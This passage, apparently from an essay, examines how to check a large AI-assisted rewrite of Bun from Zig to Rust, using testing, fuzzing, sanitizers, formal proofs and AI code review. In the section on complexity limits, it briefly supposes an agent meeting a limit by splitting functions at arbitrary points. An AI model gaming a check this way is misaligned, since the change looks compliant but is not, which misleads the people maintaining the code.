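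Both tools report only what happens during a run. Bun's team ran its suite under AddressSanitizer, but many memory bugs still reached users, presumably because no test triggered them.

AddressSanitizer also doesn't check Rust's rules about references. In the faults where compiled code wrote back an outdated count, the write went to valid memory, so AddressSanitizer could report an error only if the program later freed an object too early and then used it.

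Miri can detect the broken rule itself. It interprets Rust code step by step instead of running the compiled program, and it tracks which references may access each piece of memory. But it too can check only what actually runs. The tool's documentation, Rust's *Miri*, states that it "fundamentally cannot ensure that your code is *sound*". Repeating the run with different random choices, such as the order in which threads take turns, covers more executions but never all of them.

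Miri is also slow, does not support networking and can't call most code written in other languages. It therefore can't check much of Bun, which handles network connections and depends on a C++ JavaScript engine. The faults with outdated values arose when Rust functions ran the user's JavaScript through that engine, so Miri couldn't have run those functions without a substitute for the engine. Miri is better suited to self-contained parts such as parsers and data structures. Sumner says Bun's servers run Miri on a growing share of the code.

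### Testing the check itself

If a check finds no faults, either the program is right or the check is weak. Mutation testing helps to tell which by planting faults on purpose. The score is

faults caught / (faults planted − faults that don't change behaviour).

Suppose the calendar function treats a year as a leap year if it is divisible by 4 but not by 100, or divisible by 400. The table shows five planted faults and whether two sets of tests catch them.

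| Planted fault | Tests for 2023 and 2024 | Tests for 1900 and 2000 added |
|---|---|---|
| 4 becomes 5 | Caught | Caught |
| "Not by 100" becomes "by 100" | Caught | Caught |
| "Or" becomes "and" | Caught | Caught |
| 100 becomes 101 | Missed | Caught |
| 400 becomes 401 | Missed | Caught |

The score rises from 60 to 100 per cent, although the first two tests already ran the whole rule. The missed faults also suggest which tests to add.

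In Hassnain's experiment, 1,892 faults were planted in one version of C2SaferRust's utilities. The scripts missed 935 that Hassnain could not show to be harmless, and 619 of those were in code that no input had run. A stricter comparison cannot help with code that never runs, so the check mainly needed more varied inputs.

Mutation testing takes a lot of computing time for a large program, since in principle the whole check has to run again for each planted fault. A team can reduce that time by planting only a random sample of faults. The faults usually planted are also simpler than many porting mistakes. Bun's team could get a more relevant score by undoing its fixes for the 19 known regressions, one at a time, and counting how many its current checks catch.

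### Real use as a test

These generated inputs are not a fair sample of what users do, but replayed production traffic comes closer to one. A team records requests to the old version of a service, sends copies to the new version and compares the answers, while users still get the old version's answers.

The new version must not charge a customer's card a second time, so the team has to replace payments, emails and similar actions with stand-ins. The replay doesn't test those parts. Both versions need the same starting data, and the recordings may contain private information. The method also requires access to the traffic. Bun's developers can't record traffic on other companies' servers, but a company that runs its own service on Bun could replay its own requests before upgrading.

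In a staged release, the new version serves a small share of real users. The team watches for errors and slowdowns, then expands the release or withdraws it. This needs no stand-ins, but users suffer any faults, and rare faults take time to appear. Suppose a service handles 1,000 requests a second and sends 1 per cent of them to the new version. A fault that affects one request in a million will occur about once every 28 hours. By the rule of three, the team needs to wait about three and a half days for a 95 per cent chance that the fault occurs at least once. If the fault produces a slightly wrong invoice instead of an error, the team may not notice it at all.

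In Bun's staged release, Claude Code provided startup times from real users' machines, which no test suite could do. But Claude Code is unlikely to use Bun's development server, so it probably could not have revealed the regression that stopped some React pages from reloading there.

### What a proof establishes

A formal proof starts from a specification, which states exactly what should be true. The proof derives that statement step by step from accepted rules, and a program called a proof checker verifies each step.

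VERT's faulty translation of n(2n − 1) shows how a short proof can cover infinitely many inputs. The Rust code adds the first n odd numbers. For n = 1, the sum is 1, which is 1². If the sum for some n is n², then adding the next odd number gives

n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)².

The sum is therefore n² for every n, ignoring numbers too large for the computer to store. A proof that the translation was right would need n² = n(2n − 1), which simplifies to n² = n and is true only when n is 0 or 1, so the proof would fail and reveal the mistake.

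A team can prove two different kinds of statement about a rewrite. One is that the new program has a desirable property φ:

φ(x, Q(x)) for every x in D.

The other is that the new program is behaviourally equivalent to the old one.

A version of Bun that did nothing and exited normally would have the property "never crashes", but would not be equivalent to Bun.

### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

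The largest recent project of this kind proved properties of programs rather than equivalence between them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with Theorem, a formal verification company, on 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for fuzzing open-source software. Each library already had small test programs that passed a fuzzer's inputs to it. Claude proved that these programs were safe on every permitted input, not only those the fuzzer tried.

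EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the limits of the result:

- The proofs cover 239 of these test programs, not every way of using the libraries.
- Each input must be smaller than 64 megabytes.
- The programs run on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux.
- The programs exit normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.

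The input limit is generous, since the number of possible inputs below 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. The last point is more restrictive, because a compression library that returned the wrong data could satisfy it as long as it didn't crash or fail an assertion.

The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 750,000 lines for each test program. Nobody could review that much text, but only the proof checker has to. People still need to examine the specification and the machine model, because a mistake in either would make a valid proof misleading.

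Anthropic sells Claude and benefits from the result, but anyone with the proofs can run the checker on them. The work also found bugs that had gone undetected for years in libraries that people had been fuzzing, which is good evidence that proof finds faults that fuzzing misses.

Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) announced a proof covering a Linux program's entire execution on the more common x86 processors. Proofs about machine code apply whatever language the program was written in, and they don't require trust in the compiler.

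### Proving a translation equivalent

The most relevant result for a rewrite comes from R2C2, a tool that proves that a Rust program preserves the behaviour of the C program it came from (Kim, Ryu and Hong, *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, November 2026). R2C2 compiles both programs into LLVM IR, an intermediate language that C and Rust compilers share. AI agents then write a proof about the two compiled programs, and the proof checker Rocq verifies it.

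R2C2 proves refinement, which means that everything the new program can do is something the old program was allowed to do:

Behaviours(Q) ⊆ Behaviours(P).

If the old program's behaviour is undefined on some input, any behaviour of the new program is correct there. Refinement includes this exception in its definition, whereas differential testing has to discard such inputs separately.

One example function sorts a list and then looks for two equal neighbours. The C and Rust versions store the list differently and have different loops. The proof shows that both loops start by comparing the same pair of items, and that whenever they compare the same pair, they either both stop with the same answer or both move on to the same next pair. The proof therefore covers lists of every length.

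Kim and colleagues tried R2C2 on 519 translations by a recent OpenAI model and ran two older tools on the same programs.

| Tool | Accepted | Reported a difference | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2C2 | 486 | 26 | 7 |
| VERT | 158 | 132 | 229 |
| RustAssure | 147 | 74 | 298 |

Only 3 of the 26 differences R2C2 reported were real. In the other 23, the C code had undefined behaviour that the compiler had turned into something definite. VERT's reports were less reliable. Of its 132 reports, 120 concerned translations that R2C2 had proved correct, and all 120 were false alarms.

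One of the three real faults appears only for enormous strings. The C program stores the length in a 32-bit integer, so it records a string of 2^32 + 3 characters as having length 3 and processes only three characters. The Rust version also records a length of 3, but then goes through the whole string and crashes. A tester would be unlikely to try a string of four billion characters. The other two faults occur when the computer runs out of memory, and some teams would accept them.

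Each translation took 23 minutes and cost $2.91 on average, but the programs averaged only 13 lines. At the same cost per line, proving all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code would cost about $117,000, less than the port cost. That estimate is almost certainly too low, because longer programs are harder. A 312-line image library took 19.6 hours, more than twice as long per line.

The approach could in principle apply to Bun's port, because Zig can also compile to LLVM IR. The main obstacles are probably technical rather than financial. R2C2 assumes that the translation uses only safe Rust, but Bun's port also contains unsafe Rust. Somebody would also have to describe mathematically how the JavaScript engine, the network and the operating system behave. R2C2's descriptions cover about 100 library functions and compiler operations.

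### Proofs that prove less than they seem to

A proof can be valid and still establish nothing useful. A model checker searches for an execution that violates an assertion. If no execution reaches the assertion, the tool finds no violation and reports success. Logicians call such a result vacuous, meaning it is true only because there are no cases that could make it false.

VERT's model checking had this flaw: none of its recorded successes reached the assertion meant to compare the C and Rust results.

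Replacing an assertion with a false one, such as 1 = 2, is an easy way to detect whether it is unreachable. If the tool still reports success, it isn't checking anything. *Heimdall* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates eBPF programs, which run inside the Linux kernel, from C to Rust and accepts a translation only if a symbolic check finds it equivalent. The developers took a similar precaution by testing the check on translations they knew to be wrong. Theirs is the only system in Hassnain's survey whose developers did this.

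A proof may also be about something other than the program people run. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses how Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had a model rewrite part of Anthropic's software as a formal description in Lean, which led to 16 proposed bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, welcome the fixes but point out that a proof covers only its own model and specification. If the Lean description differs from the code, the code can still be wrong. R2C2 reduces this risk by starting from the compiler's output.

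People also use the vocabulary of proof loosely. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but notes that people mean many different things by "formally verified", and that verified systems can still have bugs. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reading Code to Reading Spec*, describe a system that "proves semantic equivalence" by turning code into a written specification and rebuilding the code from that alone. The definition of equivalence covers every input, but the actual check runs the project's existing tests and calculates

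fidelity = tests passed by both versions / tests passed by the original.

A fidelity of 100 per cent means only that the new code passes every test the old code passed. Bun had the same kind of evidence on 14 May.

### Which method finds which fault

The table compares the methods on four kinds of fault. It leaves out mutation testing, which evaluates the other checks, and architectural faults, which none of these methods detect.

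| Method | Wrong results | Crashes and memory faults | Leaks and slowdowns | Bugs copied from the old program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential testing | On generated inputs | Crashes that only one version has | If it also compares time and memory | No |
| Mock-based checks | Within one method | Crashes within one method | No | No |
| Property-based testing | If they break a stated property | Crashes | Only with a stated limit | If they break a stated property |
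| Coverage-guided fuzzing | Only with a second program or a property | Crashes; more with AddressSanitizer | Inputs that make the program hang | Crashes |
| AddressSanitizer and LeakSanitizer | No | Invalid accesses during the run | Leaks during the run | Memory faults |
| Miri | No | Undefined behaviour during the run | Some leaks | Memory faults in code it can run |
| Traffic replay | On recorded requests | Crashes on recorded requests | Yes, under realistic load | No |
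| Staged release | If somebody notices | Crashes that users trigger | Yes | If somebody notices |
| Proof of a property | If the property excludes them | All within the model, if the property excludes them | Only if the property sets a limit | If they break the property |
| Proof of equivalence | All within the model | All within the model, where the old program is defined | No | No |

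## Reviewing a rewrite too large to read

Tests, fuzzing and proofs can't assess how a program is organised, so somebody or something still has to read the code. Suppose a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour for six hours a day. The Bun merge added 1,009,272 lines, so reading them once would take

1,009,272 / (200 × 6) ≈ 841 person-days,

or nearly four working years. Sumner's estimate for writing the port by hand, three engineers for a year, comes to about 660 person-days. At this rate, then, reading the port takes longer than writing it. Finishing within the port's 11 days would have required about 76 readers. The rate is only an assumption, but doubling it still leaves 420 person-days, before anyone compares the new files with half a million lines of Zig.

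At Bun, two AI reviewers per change did most of the reading. Sumner also read a lot of the code side by side with the Zig, though he doesn't say how much. Michaellady found no approving review by a person on the pull request, so no second person formally signed off on the port. Sumner's own reading would not appear as an approval, because GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests.

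### How adversarial review caught a memory fault

Sumner had separate instances of Claude do the reviewing because he thinks an instance that has written code wants it accepted, much as a programmer would.

One fault that a reviewer caught this way was in Bun's code for starting other programs. Bun opens pipes to receive such a program's output and later has to close them. The new code went wrong in four steps:

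1. It held each pipe in a `Box`, a Rust type that owns a piece of memory and frees it automatically when the `Box` goes out of use.
2. It asked libuv, a C library that handles input and output, to close the pipe. libuv does this later, so it kept the pipe's address.
3. The `Box` went out of use immediately, and Rust freed the memory while libuv still had the address. This is a use-after-free.
4. When libuv finished closing the pipe, it called a function that freed the same memory again, which is a double-free.

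The code compiled because Rust's compiler can't track what a C library does with an address. The reviewer saw only the changed lines and had to work out the order of events from them. The fix used `Box::leak`, which stops Rust from freeing the memory, so that only libuv's later call frees it. The bug came from Rust's automatic cleanup, which Zig lacks and for which Sumner had chosen Rust.

In later stages of the port, a third agent settled disagreements between the two reviewers. According to michaellady, verifying agents had to reject a reported difference unless they could point to it in both the Zig and the Rust code. Michaellady believes such rules helped the process find more bugs, but they seem more likely to have reduced the number found, because they remove real faults that are hard to demonstrate along with false alarms.

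Sumner describes three of the "many" bugs that adversarial review caught, but doesn't say how many it caught in total or how many false alarms it raised. The reviewers missed all 19 known regressions. After the merge, 11 rounds of AI security review found more problems, 36 of which the team fixed within two days.

The team also dropped three automatic fixes from that first batch. One was meant to fix a leak in the code for encrypted connections but introduced a use-after-free. Another stored a temporary reference in a field whose contents had to stay valid for the whole run. The third added a check to the archive-unpacking code, but the check never took effect. All three were caught before they reached users only because the fixes were reviewed separately. Michaellady concludes that teams should trust agents to find security faults but not to repair them. Three bad fixes are too few to establish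 that, but they are a good reason to review repairs as strictly as new code.

### What AI reviewers miss

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) traced 1,000 known bugs in 98 open-source projects to the changes that had introduced them. Agents then reviewed each change without being told it contained a bug. In its first five comments, Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9 per cent of the bugs, up from 47.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier. Opus 5 found 79.6 per cent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge, but only 64.2 per cent of those that people discovered afterwards, which are more like the regressions in a port.

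Half of these changes were under 190 lines. Agents did worse on larger changes and on bugs that weren't visible in the changed lines. But Bun's reviewers had an advantage because they could compare each translated file with its original.

The agents' main difficulty was understanding the code. They opened the faulty file in 95.6 per cent of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2 per cent. In a change to the browser automation tool Selenium, every model approved a faulty condition because it was described as working in both a comment and the change's description. Sumner's rule against long comments defending workarounds may therefore also help to keep reviewers from being misled.

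Yang and colleagues did not measure false findings, but *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured how often AI reviewers accepted wrong patches and how often they rejected correct ones. It used 90 patches for the web framework Django that had all passed the project's usual benchmark tests. After applying stricter tests and checking the labels, the researchers judged 55 of them wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67 per cent of the wrong patches at low effort and 45 per cent at high effort, the lowest rate of any setting. Across three models and three effort levels, the reviewers rejected correct patches in 27 of 315 reviews (about 9 per cent).

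The 45 per cent figure may be too harsh on the reviewers. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks, so accepting the patch may have been reasonable. Shen's company makes an AI review gate, so he has little reason to exaggerate how much such reviewers miss.

A reviewer whose comments are useful can still miss important bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) rated 78 per cent of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the product detected only 8.1 per cent of the known defects. The best agents in the test, which used older models than Opus 5, found about a third.

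False findings waste time and can do damage. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 39 per cent of developers complained of too many AI comments, and 32 per cent attributed wrong comments to the AI's lack of project knowledge. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate prompts can make a model more likely to criticise correct code. Telling a model to assume that the code is wrong could have the same effect, and in an automated port another agent may then try to fix code that was already correct.

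### Whether a second reviewer helps

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share m of the faults. The share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m(1 − m),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With m at 30 per cent, the pair misses 9 per cent if their misses are unrelated (ρ = 0), 19.5 per cent if ρ is 0.5, and the full 30 per cent if they always miss the same faults (ρ = 1).

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two reviewers from one model family are close to the last case because they share their training. The measurements are less clear. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers on 30 AI-written programs, tutorials and scripts containing 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7 per cent of the errors. When another company's model did one of the two reviews, the pair found 56.7 per cent. But two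 reviews by that other model did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Only ten of the 30 items were programs.

Yang and colleagues found that pooling reviews from three different models caught slightly fewer bugs in the top five comments than pooling three reviews from one model.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues tested two models on 116 programming problems in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), with each model reviewing programs the other had written. The reviewer could rewrite the program but not run it. The table shows the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

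| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude repaired three of its own programs and broke three others. GPT-5.5 improved its own programs considerably but made Claude's worse. A model can therefore find many of its own mistakes, as Bun's reviewers did, and a different model can make the code worse if it is weaker at programming.

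### Turning architecture into rules

AI reviewers are particularly weak at judging structure. Yang and colleagues found that human reviewers were much better than agents at catching maintainability problems, while agents were better at catching severe bugs.

Developers can turn some structural requirements into automatic tests. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) calls these "fitness functions" and names ArchUnit as one tool that runs them. The most common kind concerns dependencies. The team lists the permitted dependencies, A, and a program reads the code to find the actual ones, E. The code passes if

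E ⊆ A.

In the billing program, for example, the invoice code is allowed to use the calendar code, but not the reverse. If an agent makes the calendar code look up a customer's invoice, this test will fail even if every output is still right.

In Bun, Rust's compiler already rejects circular dependencies between crates. It also requires each crate to list the others it uses, but an agent can add to that list. To keep the parser independent of the web server, for example, a team needs a separate rule and a person to approve exceptions.

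Only some rules are this definite. *ContextCov* (2026) checks compliance with instructions that developers write for agents, such as a requirement in the code editor VS Code to keep shared utilities in the lowest layer. A program can check where a file is and what it imports. Judging whether a function belongs in its part of the codebase requires understanding the function's purpose, so the tool uses a language model for this and issues only a warning.

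Even when the rules are definite, a checker can miss violations or reject good code. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which ten checkers reported, on average, only 77 per cent of the dependencies in test code. *ArchGuard-APR* (2026) notes that people write the list of permitted dependencies, and a mistake in it can make the checker reject good code.

Limits on complexity and duplication need no such list. A fixed limit would immediately reject much of a mechanical port, because the port inherits the old program's long functions. The team can instead record the current figures and reject any change that makes them worse. But an agent can meet a complexity limit by splitting a function at arbitrary points, and fffej's library, in which one class did everything, would probably have passed.

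Compile-time assertions are narrower and much harder to evade. The compiler checks each one while building the program and stops if the assertion is false. Michaellady counted 148 in Bun's merged code. One requires a type that represents JavaScript expressions to occupy exactly 16 bytes. A parser creates a great many values of this type, so making it larger would use more memory without changing any output.

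All these rules compare the code with a design that somebody has already chosen. Suppose the billing program has one part for domestic invoices and another for foreign ones. Its functions are simple and it has no forbidden dependencies, so it passes every rule. Then the government introduces a tax that depends on the product, and programmers have to change both parts. Dividing the program by product would have made this change easier and others harder. Which division is better depends on what the company will need, and that information isn't in the code.

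Rules also lapse if nothing enforces them. Bun's porting guide required a status note at the end of every Rust file. Two days after the merge, michaellady found one in only 1 of 1,448 files. The agents' prompts mentioned the note, but no program checked for it. Agents may have written many notes that the team later removed in a clean-up, as it did with the porting guide. Either way, maintainers were left with almost none, whereas the compiler still checked the 148 assertions on every build.

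### What happens to human review and understanding

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they merged. They succeeded in the tenth month. The total number of changes tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as follows:

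| Share of changes with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair. But developers reverse a change only when they notice something wrong, so the measure would not detect code that was becoming harder to maintain.

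Reading code also teaches the reader how the program works. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they were not significantly faster on average. The paper also quotes an Anthropic employee on days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

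Bun's engineers had an advantage over those learners because they already knew the program and the port kept its structure. That advantage will fade as agents change the code. Sumner wrote in August that most of Bun's pull requests now came from "Claude prompting Claude", according to a post that Piirainen quotes.

### Choosing what people read

A team that can't read everything can start with the code where a mistake would do the most harm, such as unsafe blocks. In July, Bun's unsafe blocks contained about 27,000 lines, which one person could read in 23 days at the rate assumed above. The reviewer would also have to read some of the surrounding safe code, because it can break assumptions that the unsafe blocks rely on. The team could also prioritize code that handles untrusted input and code that agents had to redesign rather than translate.

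Reviewers can read a random sample of the remaining files. If 5 per cent of the files have a fault that a reader would recognise, a sample of 45 has a 90 per cent chance of including at least one. Bun's port averaged about 540 lines for each original Zig file, so reading 45 files of that length would take about 20 days. Reading the sample and the unsafe blocks would take 43 person-days, compared with 841 for the whole port.

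The sample is useful for showing whether the unread files can be trusted. Fixing the faults in it would barely improve the program, because it would contain only two or three of the roughly 72 faulty files. If the sample contains several faults of one kind, agents can search the whole codebase for others like them.

Bodkin and colleagues also propose checking whether people understand a sample of the work. They designed their audits for AI companies' research, but the method would suit a rewrite. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, partly by risk and partly at random, and the people responsible explain its design and behaviour without help from AI. If they fail, any release that depends on that work is stopped. Bodkin and colleagues have not yet tested whether this prevents faults.

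They consider it unreasonable to expect one person to answer for every detail, and require only that someone on the team can answer each question. A team can still name one owner of the whole design, who knows what each part is for and approves changes to the dependency rules. The owner should also be able to refuse a feature that works but doesn't fit the design. Basecamp 5 lacked this check when designers' changes damaged it. Sumner comes closest to this role at Bun, though nobody can closely follow thousands of automated commits a month.

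### A trial of the cost of change

Reviewers can only predict whether code will be easy to change. After a rewrite, a team can measure it by running the fifty-change experiment suggested earlier on the old and new versions, in four steps:

1. Choose 50 typical bug fixes and features from users' open requests, before looking at the new code, and write hidden tests for them.
2. Have agents make each change three times on each version, in separate sessions, because results vary.
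3. Record the cost, the time, whether the hidden tests pass and whether anything else breaks.
4. Repeat some of the changes with human programmers, making sure that nobody does the same change twice.

For each change i, let r_i be the cost on the new code divided by the cost on the old. The team can then calculate the geometric mean,

(r₁ × r₂ × … × r₅₀)^(1/50).

The geometric mean treats halving and doubling as opposites. If one change costs half as much on the new code and another costs twice as much, the geometric mean of the two ratios is 1, while the ordinary average of 1.25 would wrongly suggest that the new code is worse. Failed attempts can be cheap, so the team should also compare the cost per successful change.

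The agents' part of the trial needs 300 runs. At $5 each, the runs would cost $1,500, less than 1 per cent of what Bun's port would have cost at public prices. Even at $50 each, they would cost less than a tenth as much as the port. For Bun, the result would combine the effects of structure and language, because a model may be better at Rust than at Zig. That doesn't matter to a team deciding which version to keep, but it would matter to one deciding whether to restructure the Rust code.

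The closest evidence is a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues (2026), *Echoes of AI*, which He and colleagues cite. Developers took over code that others had written with AI assistants, and the experiment did not find this code harder to maintain than code written without them. It did not test programs that agents had rewritten in full.

The trial also assumes that future changes will resemble the requests in the sample. A company planning to take its product in a new direction should add some changes of that kind to the sample, even if no user has asked for them.
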